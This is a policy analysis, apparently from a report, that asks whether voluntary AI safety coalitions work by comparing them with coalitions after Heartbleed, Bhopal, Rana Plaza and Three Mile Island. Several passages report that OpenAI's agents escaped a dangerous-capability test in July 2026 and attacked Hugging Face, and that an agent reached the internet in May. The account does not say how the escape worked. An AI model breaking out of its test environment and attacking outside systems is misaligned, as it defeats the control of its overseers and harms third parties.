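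Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Small changes between editions mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition because its new score, 2.28, was 0.02 below the cutoff.

The July break-in provides a rough check on these grades. The Index, published in early July, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, which includes how companies test for dangerous capabilities. Days later, OpenAI's agents escaped from such a test and attacked Hugging Face.

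The experts could not have foreseen this from their evidence, because the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting it on 3 June, before OpenAI disclosed that an agent had reached the internet in May. The grade may also have been fair for what it covered. OpenAI ranked first because it ran a broad set of tests and let outsiders take part, but a company can do both without isolating its tests properly.

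OpenAI also had the highest score in the White House audit, so the incident is a good reason not to treat a high score as evidence of security. One incident does not show that high-scoring companies are less secure, especially since companies with more capable models have more opportunities to fail.

### Compliance without a comparison

Even full compliance would not show that a pledge changed what companies do, because Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only after they had signed. A company that had been red-teaming its models for years got the same point as one that started because of the pledge. The researchers recommend that companies report what they did about each commitment, so that outsiders can see whether signing made a difference.

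The audit contains one comparison between members and non-members of a coalition. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%. Part of the gap arises because Forum membership alone earned two of the 30 points. Without those two questions, the gap falls from 34 percentage points to about 30.

The rest of the gap probably has more to do with which companies join. The Forum's members include the largest developers, which have staff to test models and write reports. Its four founders started it in the same month they made their White House pledges, so nobody can separate the Forum's influence on them from that of the pledges. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, ten months after signing, so an auditor could have scored them before and after they joined, but no such comparison has surfaced.

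A pledge can also appear to succeed because the danger was small. According to the Brennan Center, no direct evidence has emerged that deceptive AI content swung a major election in 2024. The accord may have helped, or the threat may have been weaker than people feared.

Audits may themselves change companies' behaviour. The Future of Life Institute wants its grades to put reputational pressure on companies. With its July grades, the institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before staff used a model widely, and by November OpenAI required such a review. But the break-in happened between those dates and is the likelier cause.

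Auditors with inside access could deal with secrecy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that nobody can confirm AI companies' safety and security claims with confidence, and proposes that qualified outsiders examine the companies' systems and practices directly. No standardised external audits of safety frameworks exist yet, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

An auditor inside Anthropic could check whether the company limits access to its model weights. To tell whether the 2023 pledge caused any limits, she would also need to know who had access before Anthropic signed, and how access changed over the same period at similar companies that did not sign.

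## Earlier coalitions in software security

After a serious flaw in OpenSSL, a free encryption library, came to light in 2014, technology companies formed a coalition to pay for repairs. The project's code and the record of changes to it are public, so researchers can compare the project before and after the coalition formed. This kind of comparison is harder for AI pledges because auditors rarely know what companies did before they signed.

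### Heartbleed and the Core Infrastructure Initiative

On 7 April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and private encryption keys from other people's computers. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites an estimate that the flaw exposed 24% to 55% of popular encrypted websites.

The project behind this software had no full-time developers and received about $2,000 a year in donations. It had almost 1,500 unresolved issues, no policy for handling security flaws and no release plan.

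The Linux Foundation started the Core Infrastructure Initiative (CII) that same month with a dozen companies, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. CII and the Open Secure AI Alliance both formed within weeks of an incident, but only CII paid for work on what had failed. It funded two full-time OpenSSL developers and an outside audit of the code. It also supported the project's first face-to-face meeting, where members drafted a release strategy, a style guide and a security policy. Donations paid for two more developers.

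Walden measured the project before and after:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the code per month | 46 | 169 |
| People contributing per month | 7 | 21 |
| Size of the code, in statements | 113,341 | 101,081 |
| Automated unit tests | 42 | 152 |
| Share of CII's good-practice criteria met | 62% | All, by February 2016 |
| Flaws reported per year | 7 (the four years before Heartbleed) | 30 (2014–2016), then 7 (2017–2019) |
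| Average severity of flaws, out of 10 | 5.5 (the four years before Heartbleed) | 4.2 (2017–2019) |

The rise in reported flaws was good news. Only five of the 91 flaws reported between 2014 and 2016 were in code written after Heartbleed, so developers were mostly finding old mistakes. The count was low before 2014 because few people were looking. The same could happen with AI incidents. If SAFE works, reports should rise at first, and critics might mistake this for worsening security.

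The project also deleted 315 source files in the two years after Heartbleed, many of them for obsolete systems and insecure old protocols. This probably helped security as much as some of the repairs did, because attackers cannot exploit deleted code.

The good-practice score is less independent than the other measures because CII wrote the criteria, and projects that CII was paying had a reason to meet them. But the criteria include sensible requirements, such as testing the code automatically and giving outsiders a way to report flaws.

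### Who did the work, and whether it lasted

By December 2014 the OpenSSL team had grown from two main developers to fifteen members, four of them paid to work full time. Many outsiders helped too. The project had 51 contributors in the 16 years before Heartbleed and 554 in the five and a half years after it, although 60% of the later group made only one change.

Continuous testing by one company seems to have found more vulnerabilities in OpenSSL than the CII's single, jointly funded audit. The auditors reported two possible ways for an attacker to run code, two possible ways to crash the software, and some lesser problems, but only one entry in OpenSSL's list of vulnerabilities credits them. Nine entries credit OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that keeps feeding a program unusual inputs to make it fail. The comparison is rough because most entries do not name a tool.

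OpenSSL had let good habits lapse before. In 2006 the project began fixing bugs found by Coverity, a tool that scans code for mistakes. There is no mention of Coverity in the code's history between January 2009 and May 2014, one month after Heartbleed was disclosed.

This time the habits lasted at least until 2019, when Walden's data end. The code kept getting simpler, and the project still used automated testing and scanning. Formatting had become slightly less consistent since the 2015 clean-up, but it was far better than before Heartbleed. Paid staff and written rules probably sustained these habits, since neither depends on the public remembering Heartbleed.

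### What a before-and-after comparison can prove

Walden used a method called regression discontinuity, which looks for a sudden jump in a measure at a chosen date. The model is:

y = α + τD + β₁(t − c) + β₂D(t − c) + error

Here y is the measure, t is the month and c is the cut-off date. D is 0 before the cut-off and 1 after it. The first part, α + β₁(t − c), describes the trend before the cut-off. τ is the size of the jump and β₂ is the change in the trend. For changes to the code, α is 46 and τ is 122, which gives about 169 changes a month just after Heartbleed.

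Before Heartbleed, the number of changes per month was flat or falling slightly. That trend is an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, so the project was very unlikely to have more than tripled its activity that spring by coincidence.

The evidence on code quality is a little weaker. Walden chose February 2015 as the cut-off after seeing a jump in the graphs, which makes a large measured jump more likely. Walden did check the project's records, which show that developers reformatted the whole code base that month. The evidence on activity is more reliable because its cut-off was the month of Heartbleed.

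Heartbleed brought OpenSSL publicity, volunteers, donations and CII's money at about the same time. The method estimates their combined effect, so even a perfect measurement of the jump would not show how much of it CII caused. Some of the change would surely have happened without the coalition, because donations alone paid for two developers.

CII still deserves much of the credit. It paid half of OpenSSL's full-time developers, and the project wrote several of its policies at a meeting that CII supported. Comparing OpenSSL with a similar library that received as much attention but no CII money would give a better estimate of CII's effect. Walden planned to compare OpenSSL with GnuTLS, another encryption library, and BoringSSL, Google's version of OpenSSL.

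OpenSSL is also only one project, and it was unusually easy to help. It was important, had almost no money and was run by people who wanted to fix it, so funding removed the main obstacle. OpenAI had plenty of money and engineers when its agents escaped in July 2026. A coalition that wants to change a frontier lab has to influence the lab's priorities, which CII never had to do. CII's members paid other people to improve software and did not have to change how they ran their own companies. Akrites is much closer to this model than the Alliance is.

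After a repair for the Heartbleed flaw was published, the hundred most popular websites fixed the flaw within 48 hours, but less popular ones took longer.

### Log4Shell and the money that followed

In 2020 the Linux Foundation brought CII's work into a new body, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). In December 2021 a flaw called Log4Shell became public. It was in Log4j, a free program that many Java applications use to record events, and an attacker could take over a computer by getting it to record a specially written line of text. Like OpenSSL before it, Log4j was a neglected project maintained by volunteers, and the repair of OpenSSL had done little to protect Log4j's users.

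In May 2022 industry leaders presented a two-year plan to secure open-source software for about $150 million. Several large technology companies pledged about $30 million of that. No known public account compares these pledges with what the companies paid.

Spending by Alpha-Omega, a grant programme within the Linux Foundation, is easier to follow. Since 2022 it has paid for audits and for security specialists who work inside open-source projects. By March 2026 it had made over 70 grants worth more than $20 million in total, according to the Linux Foundation, or somewhat under $300,000 each on average. That total is about two-thirds of what companies pledged in 2022, but they may have kept more or less of the pledge than that, because they could have spent pledged money elsewhere and some of Alpha-Omega's donors had not made the pledge.

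Most of what is known about Alpha-Omega's results comes from its donors. Mark Ryland, a security director at Amazon's cloud business, credits it with enabling critical repairs in Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs, and PyPI, the main library of Python packages. He says it also helped the Rust Foundation introduce a safer way for developers to publish their packages. These are useful achievements that others can check. But Ryland did not say how many flaws the grants had fixed or how many would have remained without them, and nobody seems to have studied Alpha-Omega's projects as Walden studied OpenSSL.

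In March 2026, AI and technology companies gave $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, including $2.5 million from Amazon's cloud business, to help maintainers deal with the large number of AI-generated reports. The $12.5 million is more than half of everything Alpha-Omega had granted until then.

The $12.5 million in grants is a large sum for open-source security, though still small relative to the task. It would pay for 50 engineers for one year, assuming each costs $250,000. Alpha-Omega's co-founder, Michael Winser, hopes to bring AI security help to hundreds of thousands of projects. Split evenly among just 100,000 projects, the grants would come to $125 each. The money could therefore pay for tools that many projects share, or for people at a few important ones, but it could not give every project the support CII gave OpenSSL.

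Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, warned in the same announcement that "Grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem". He thought OpenSSF's staff could help maintainers sort through the reports. In 2014, OpenSSL had nobody paid to look for flaws. Now that AI finds flaws easily, the shortage is of people to check each report.

OpenSSF's own output is mostly guidance and training. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members, Added AI Security Resources* (2026) lists a guide to writing secure Python code, advice on a new European security law and a book on AI for maintainers. It also describes a campaign in which dozens of projects met OpenSSF's baseline security standard and published their first formal analysis of how someone might attack them. This is the most promising item because the projects changed something, whereas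 a guide may go unread. The announcement gives no information on whether the projects had fewer flaws afterwards.

### Sharing threats under legal protection

Companies also warn each other about attacks, for example through an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), which serves a single industry such as banking or healthcare. ISACs keep much of what their members exchange confidential, so it is hard for outsiders to judge their effect.

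A service run by the US government has left a much better public record. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) protects companies that share information about cyber threats with the government or with each other. According to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*, the 2015 Act limits these companies' liability and includes protections covering disclosure, legal privilege and regulators' use of what they share. Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026) adds that companies also get antitrust protection. Congress also required regular reports on how well the sharing worked.

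In 2016 the Department of Homeland Security launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free, voluntary service run by its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A participant sends in an indicator, such as the internet address of a computer that attackers are using. Software checks the indicator for personal information and passes doubtful cases to a person. AIS then sends it to the other participants, whose systems can block the address automatically. CISA hides the sender's identity unless the sender agrees to reveal it.

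The service is a test of whether companies share threat information when the law protects them. The following figures come from the DHS inspector general's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). "Others" are mostly companies, but include state and local governments, ISACs and foreign partners.

| Year | Federal agencies | Others | Total participants | Indicators shared |
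|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1,732,389 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10,281,582 |

Even in the years of growth, very few participants contributed anything. DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) found that only two of 188 participants shared indicators in 2017, and nine of 252 in 2018. The rest only received them, which is the free-riding that the economic models predict.

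Some non-contributors may have had nothing new to share, and others may have shared through an ISAC or a security company instead. The low numbers are still striking, because legal protection was in force throughout and the information was the easiest kind to share. SAFE would ask companies to report their own failures, without a safe harbour.

### Why AIS shrank

In 2024, the inspector general found that participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022 and that shared indicators had fallen by 93%, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*.

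The two declines had different causes. Most of the indicators disappeared because one federal agency stopped sharing in 2022, citing unspecified security concerns about moving data from its own system to AIS, so the drop in indicators is almost no evidence of how companies behaved. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the part of AIS reserved for federal agencies shrank from 9,484,158 indicators in 2021 to 413,834 in 2022.

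The recovery in 2024 is just as misleading, because it came largely from one cybersecurity company that joined in March. That company supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. Without it, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million instead of 10.3 million. The collapse and recovery in the number of AIS indicators reflected one large contributor leaving and another joining.

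The inspector general blamed the loss of participants partly on CISA's failure to recruit and keep them. CISA had no strategy for doing so and paused its outreach in May 2022 without explanation. It planned an online marketplace to advertise AIS but never launched it, and some of its contact details for participants were wrong. One major organisation learned of the service only through its own research.

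The pause cannot explain most of the decline. The number of participants had already fallen from 304 to 150 in 2021, which accounts for 154 of the 169 that AIS lost by 2022. The lack of a strategy is a more plausible cause because it began earlier, but the figures do not show why so many left in a single year.

Poor information may have been another reason. In the 2020 review, 11 of 17 participants, including six of the seven private organisations, said the indicators lacked the context they needed to act on them. From an internet address alone, a security team cannot tell who is using it, how serious the threat is or whether blocking it would cut off an innocent customer. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) found the same problem. CISA has since added a score to help participants judge each indicator.

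Participants interviewed for the 2025 review were happier with AIS and called it useful. But only ten of the 135 participants the inspector general approached replied, all of them private organisations. Those who had stopped using the service were probably less likely to reply.

Officials told the same review that some organisations prefer information tailored to their own industry. That favours ISACs and could be a problem for SAFE, which is meant to serve many industries at once. For example, a water company may have no use for a lesson about isolating a training run, even if that lesson is vital to OpenAI.

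AIS also had too few people. In 2017 and 2018 it had no dedicated staff, and the share of time its manager spent on it fell from half to a fifth. Money was a less obvious problem. By 2025 the service cost about $1 million a month to run, which over a year is almost as much as the open-source grants of March 2026. Since few participants contribute, much of that money pays to distribute data from a handful of organisations.

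### A law that keeps expiring

Legal protection was not enough to make most participants contribute to AIS, but those who do contribute may still need it. Congress has made this protection unreliable. The 2015 Act expired on 30 September 2025 and was later renewed until 30 January 2026. It then lapsed for a few days until Congress extended it again on 3 February. In September, another short-term measure moved the expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

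As of 8 December 2026, the Act was due to expire in three days. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the House had introduced a bill to extend it as part of a package funding the government until 19 March. Neither chamber had passed the bill.

The obstacle to a long renewal is a separate dispute over CISA and free speech. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will support a long renewal only with new limits on CISA, which he accuses of threatening free speech. The Trump administration wants the Act renewed, as do 35 business groups, which argued in November that AI has made fast sharing more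 urgent. Paul is due to give up the chair in 2027, which could make a long renewal easier.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warns that short extensions leave companies unable to plan, because the law may lapse within months. After the first lapse, Cybersecurity Dive noted that businesses that had stopped sharing information might not resume if the law was renewed only briefly. Meanwhile, Geller's *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (2026) reports that the White House is pressing regulators to encourage more voluntary sharing.

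The lapses could show how much legal protection matters. If companies shared less in October 2025, when the Act was not in force, and more once Congress had restored it, the protection probably affected their decisions. Because one company supplies most of the indicators, the total could hide changes in how much the others shared. CISA would therefore have to count the organisations that contributed each month, but no such count appears to have been published.

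## Comparisons and a field experiment from other industries

The number of companies that share data measures effort but doesn't show whether anyone is safer. Researchers have come closer to measuring safety in industries whose companies formed coalitions after a disaster. In the chemical industry, they compared coalition members with similar non-members. In Bangladesh's clothing industry, an economist randomly chose which factories a coalition would pressure first. There is no comparison of this kind for nuclear power, but its coalition had the most power over its members.

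### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people, according to Barnett and King. The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care five years later and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices.

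The codes required certain practices but not specific results. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions but set no amount. A company could meet it by using less office paper or by redesigning a production process, as King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Companies assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check. A board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never expelled one for breaking the codes.

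SAFE has no penalties either, which makes Responsible Care its closest precedent here.

Four studies tested the programme. King and Lenox studied pollution, as did Gamper-Rabindran and Finger in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013). Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also studied accidents, in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). Barnett and King studied share prices.

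| Study | Sample | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants of about 1,500 firms, 1987–1996 | Yearly improvement of members and non-members | Members improved no faster, and perhaps more slowly |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants of 1,759 firms, 1988–2001 | Members' plants and statistically equivalent plants of non-members | Members' plants polluted 15.9% more |
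| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants of 1,867 firms, 1988–2001 | Members' plants and statistically equivalent plants of non-members | Members' plants had 69.3% fewer accidents by the main method |
| Barnett and King | 735 firms and 92 accidents, 1980–2000 | Share prices before Bhopal, after it, and after the programme began | Accidents stopped hurting other firms' shares, whether or not those firms were members |

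### Members' pollution

King and Lenox could do their study only because American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government since 1987. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

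Companies that joined the programme had worse scores than those that did not. Between 1990 and 1996, members also improved more slowly, by 0.045 points a year on a scale with a standard deviation (the usual spread between companies) of 0.8. This small gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, but that test is weak because it relies only on the few companies that joined or left during those years. The programme probably did not speed up its members' improvement, and there is only weak evidence that it slowed them down.

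The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the whole period. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it. If so, some of its benefit went to non-members, and any study that compares them with members will understate the programme's effect.

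Another difficulty is that companies choose whether to join. A company whose pollution is unusually hard to reduce might join to get help, and its slow progress would then look like the programme's fault. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a company joins but have no other effect on the outcome.

An earlier version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* uses Dow Chemical to explain the idea. If local regulators press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow will have to do much of what the programme requires anyway, so joining becomes cheaper for the whole company. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member's plant for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The economists can separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining by comparing many such plants with similar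 plants owned by non-members.

In the published study, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across the sampled plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline.

The method fails if Dow's engineers apply what they learned in New Jersey to the Louisiana plant. But that would make the Louisiana plant cleaner and the programme look better, so it could not explain an unfavourable result. A 15.9% rise in pollution is surprising for a programme meant to reduce it. One possible reason is that membership protected companies from public pressure, as King and Lenox feared. I am more confident that the programme failed to cut pollution than that it increased pollution.

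### Members' accidents

The accident study counts only serious accidents, those that killed at least one worker or sent at least three to hospital. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides on the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that members had more of these accidents than non-members, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. The favourable result therefore depends on an estimate of how many accidents members would have had outside the programme.

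To make this estimate, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the share of hazardous air pollutants in a company's toxic emissions. Federal rules required companies to cut these pollutants whether or not they joined Responsible Care, so those with a high share could join at little extra cost and gain good publicity. The equipment that cleans a factory's exhaust air does little to prevent falls or explosions, so the share should not affect accidents directly.

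By this method, members had about 1.32 accidents per 100 plants a year with the programme and would have had 4.31 without it. The difference of 2.99 is the 69.3% reduction in the table.

The size of this effect is hard to believe. It requires members' plants to be nearly four times as dangerous as non-members' plants without the programme. The model also predicts that, without the programme, members would have had 6.70 accidents per 100 plants that involved a process failure or broke a safety rule related to the codes. This is more than it predicts for all accidents combined, which is impossible because the total includes these accidents. The main result is statistically significant only at the 10% level, looser than the usual 5%, and the study found no significant effect on fatal accidents.

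Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also tried a simpler method, matching members' plants with non-members' plants that have similar measured characteristics. It gives a more plausible reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, though matching cannot correct for unmeasured differences. A reduction of that size would still prevent about $180 million in damage a year.

### Why accidents and pollution can differ

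If the programme did reduce accidents but not pollution, the most likely explanation is that companies gain more financially from preventing accidents than from cutting pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran note that a company with fewer accidents has lower insurance and liability costs. It often gains nothing from cutting pollution, because the law did not limit many of the chemicals in the data.

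Improving safety can also cost less than cutting pollution, which usually means buying equipment or redesigning a process. Managers can prevent some accidents by being more attentive, and workers have a strong reason to cooperate because they are the ones who get hurt.

Responsible Care was better suited to getting managers' attention than to paying for equipment. Chief executives had to sign their company's annual report, and those from leading firms pressed laggards at quarterly regional meetings. A chief executive embarrassed in front of his peers may order a safety review the next day, but he is less likely to rebuild a factory.

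### What happened to the industry's reputation

Barnett and King measured how far other chemical companies' shares fell in the five days after an accident, adjusting for movements in the overall market. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share price. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1%, and afterwards almost nothing.

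The improvement came mainly because accidents at members' plants began to worry investors less. This suggests that the programme was responsible, rather than a general change of mood, which should have affected reactions to accidents at non-members' plants too. Barnett and King also tested whether memories of Bhopal had faded, and found that the time since the disaster had no significant effect.

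They think openness made the difference. Members gave thousands of plant tours, paid for advertising and improved a shared emergency centre. After touring an Exxon plant, one city manager said he no longer had the fears he once did.

When a member had an accident, shares in companies outside the programme gained as much protection as members' shares, so a company could get this benefit without joining.

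Together with the pollution studies, these results suggest that an industry can repair its reputation without polluting less. But if the programme did reduce accidents, investors may have been right to worry less. An AI coalition could likewise reassure investors and legislators whether or not its members' agents became easier to contain.

### Outside certification

The industry later stopped relying on companies' own assurances. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the critical findings, the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party verification. Independent certification became compulsory for every participant in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

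The four studies cannot show whether certification helped, because their data end in 2001 or earlier. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore limit their warning to programmes without certification. A fair test has to compare the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants over the same years. Otherwise, safety gains from new regulations or equipment across the industry would look like effects of certification.

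### Two coalitions after Rana Plaza

In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which housed clothing factories, collapsed and killed 1,134 workers. Western clothing companies responded with two rival coalitions, which Boudreau (2024) describes in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*.

European buyers and labour unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which made the buyers' promises enforceable through legally binding arbitration. Several American retailers refused to sign because of the unions' role and the arbitration clause. They formed their own coalition, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety (the Bangladesh Alliance), whose 29 members included Walmart, Gap and Target.

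The Bangladesh Alliance gave outsiders less power over its members, who still had a great deal of power over the factories. A factory that did not take part in the Alliance's safety programmes lost all 29 member companies as customers. The Alliance suspended 179 factories in five and a half years, out of a supplier base of 600 to 700.

Unlike Responsible Care's members, who promised to change their own conduct, the clothing companies mostly required other businesses to change, and could buy from someone else if those businesses didn't.

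Boudreau ran her trial only among the Bangladesh Alliance's suppliers, so it cannot show whether the Accord worked better than the Alliance. It might have, since unions had a strong interest in making buyers keep their word.

### Boudreau's randomised trial

The trial tested whether the coalition could enforce a law that the government was largely not enforcing. Since 2013, Bangladesh has required every factory with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of managers and workers. The committee must meet and check the factory for hazards at least once a quarter. Factory owners resisted the law because they saw the committees as a step towards collective bargaining.

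The Bangladesh Alliance introduced all its programmes in stages, which allowed Boudreau to run an experiment. She randomly assigned 84 factories, employing nearly 92,000 workers, so that the coalition began enforcing the law immediately in 41 of them and later in the other 43. Because the assignment was random, she did not need instrumental variables to account for factories' reasons for joining.

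In the first group, four committee members from each factory had two days of training, and the committee wrote an action plan. For six months the factory had to send evidence of each activity within two or three days. The coalition checked this evidence by phone, email and visits, and repeated failure could lead to suspension.

Boudreau's team visited each factory before the programme, about five months later, and after nine or ten months. Four factories dropped out, leaving 80. In the table, SD stands for standard deviation.

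| Outcome | About five months in | Nine to ten months in |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the law | Up 0.22 SD | Up 0.22 SD |
| Observed safety and awareness | Up 0.16 SD | Up 0.08 SD, not significant |
| Job satisfaction and well-being | Down 0.14 SD, weak evidence | Up 0.07 SD, not significant |
| Daily visits to the factory clinic | Down 15–16%, weak evidence | Smaller fall, not significant |

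The clearest change was in what the committees did. By the second visit, 56% of committees in the first group had carried out a hazard check, compared with 15% in the waiting group. Workers were also somewhat more likely to wear protective equipment and use properly guarded machines. The programme had no detectable effect on wages, employment or productivity, so factories do not seem to have passed its cost on to workers.

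These gains were modest, and stronger committees did not speed up building repairs, even though a building collapse had caused the disaster. Many of the remaining repairs were expensive, and some factories had already finished most of theirs. The trial also provides little evidence about deaths, because no worker at any of the factories died in an accident during it.

Well-managed factories gained much more than badly managed ones. Boudreau sorted them by how often managers met with workers about production. Compliance rose by 0.36 standard deviations in the better-managed half and by only 0.08 in the worse-managed half, where workers' job satisfaction fell. Safety showed the same pattern, but the difference could be due to chance.

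The coalition's own records were also unreliable, which Boudreau learned only because her team checked the factories itself. Of the 36 factories that had started the programme before the second visit, 13 had a committee that had not done a hazard check, but the Bangladesh Alliance had recorded all 13 as having done one. In a couple of cases the factory had falsified the document, and in a few others managers had done the check without the committee.

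The experiment measures the effect of one additional programme, not of having a coalition at all, because the waiting factories supplied the same companies and had to follow the coalition's other safety rules. Some of them may also have started to prepare because they knew their turn was likely to come, which would make the measured effect too small. The Bangladesh Alliance helped pay for the research but had no right to block its publication.

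### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

After a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Barnett and King quote its first chairman as saying "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". Another accident anywhere in the country could have turned the public against every reactor.

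INPO combines three sources of pressure. Its teams inspect and grade plants, and they include staff from other utilities who know how a reactor runs and what a careless operator might try to hide. The utilities' own insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, has required INPO membership and considered the grades when setting premiums, so a bad grade can cost a utility money. And the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency, can close a plant.

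By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice shown its private assessment of a plant to the commission. The commission then made its own inspections and, in one case, ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO rarely needed to call on the commission, because utilities knew that it could.

This arrangement also avoids an antitrust problem, since a public agency rather than a group of rivals closes the plant. The utilities had less reason to fear each other because there were few of them and regulation limited competition between them. A manager could therefore help another company fix its reactor without losing customers to it.

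Rees concluded that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. But there is no control group, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that a scheme's effect is difficult to identify when nearly every company in an industry joins at the same time. The regulator also changed its rules after Three Mile Island, and the accident had badly frightened the utilities, so reactors might have become much safer without INPO.

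### Comparing the cases

| Coalition | Who inspected | Sanction | Outside pressure | Evidence on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before certification | Companies assessed themselves | Expulsion, never used by 2000 | Public opinion | Pollution no better; accidents possibly fewer |
| Bangladesh Accord | The coalition oversaw factories | Binding arbitration against buyers | Unions that had signed the agreement | Outside Boudreau's trial |
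| Bangladesh Alliance | The coalition checked factories | Loss of 29 customers | Public anger after Rana Plaza | Small gains in a randomised trial |
| INPO | Teams with staff from other utilities | Higher premiums or a report to the regulator | A regulator that could close plants | Favourable judgement, no control group |

Andrew King, who worked on two of the Responsible Care studies, writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective self-regulation programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that someone impartial has to judge whether members comply. He adds that the more successful programmes give members a place to negotiate new rules.

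The cases are consistent with this, but four coalitions in three industries are too few to prove it. Evidence is weakest for the coalition with the strongest sanctions. The effects were small in the coalition with the best evidence. The accident study also counts against it, because if the study is right, Responsible Care made plants safer with no outside inspection and no real penalty. Sanctions may matter less when a company benefits from keeping its promise.

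### Applying this to AI security

When an agent breaks out of a test, the developer suffers much of the damage, as a chemical company does after an accident at its own plant. Harm that criminals do with a downloaded model is more like pollution, because it falls mostly on other people. If the pattern from chemicals holds, voluntary coalitions will do more to improve how labs contain their agents than to change which models they release. This is a guess, given the doubts about the accident study.

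AI coalitions have much less leverage than the clothing companies or INPO had. OpenAI does not depend on 29 customers who could all leave at once, and no American agency licenses AI labs as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors.

It would also be much harder to tell whether an AI coalition worked, because serious incidents are rare and few companies run the most capable models. Even with 23,780 plant-years of data (one plant-year is one plant observed for one year), the accident study's main result was only marginally significant.

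Suppose five of ten frontier labs join a coalition, and the other five each have one serious incident every two years. Over four years, the outsiders would have about ten incidents, and the members would have about five if the coalition halved the rate. But if membership made no difference, chance alone would split 15 incidents at least this unevenly about 30% of the time. Researchers therefore could not tell from these counts whether the coalition had halved serious incidents or had no effect.

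Counting near misses as well would help, but researchers would first have to agree on what to count. A death or three hospital admissions is easy to recognise. The July break-in could be one incident, or about 700 if each agent that took part is counted separately, so two labs with identical problems might report very different numbers.

Many incidents also stay secret. The law required chemical companies to report their emissions and serious accidents whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care, so researchers had the same data on members and non-members. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. SAFE would collect reports only from its own members, so researchers could not use them to compare members with non-members, and much of the detail would be confidential.

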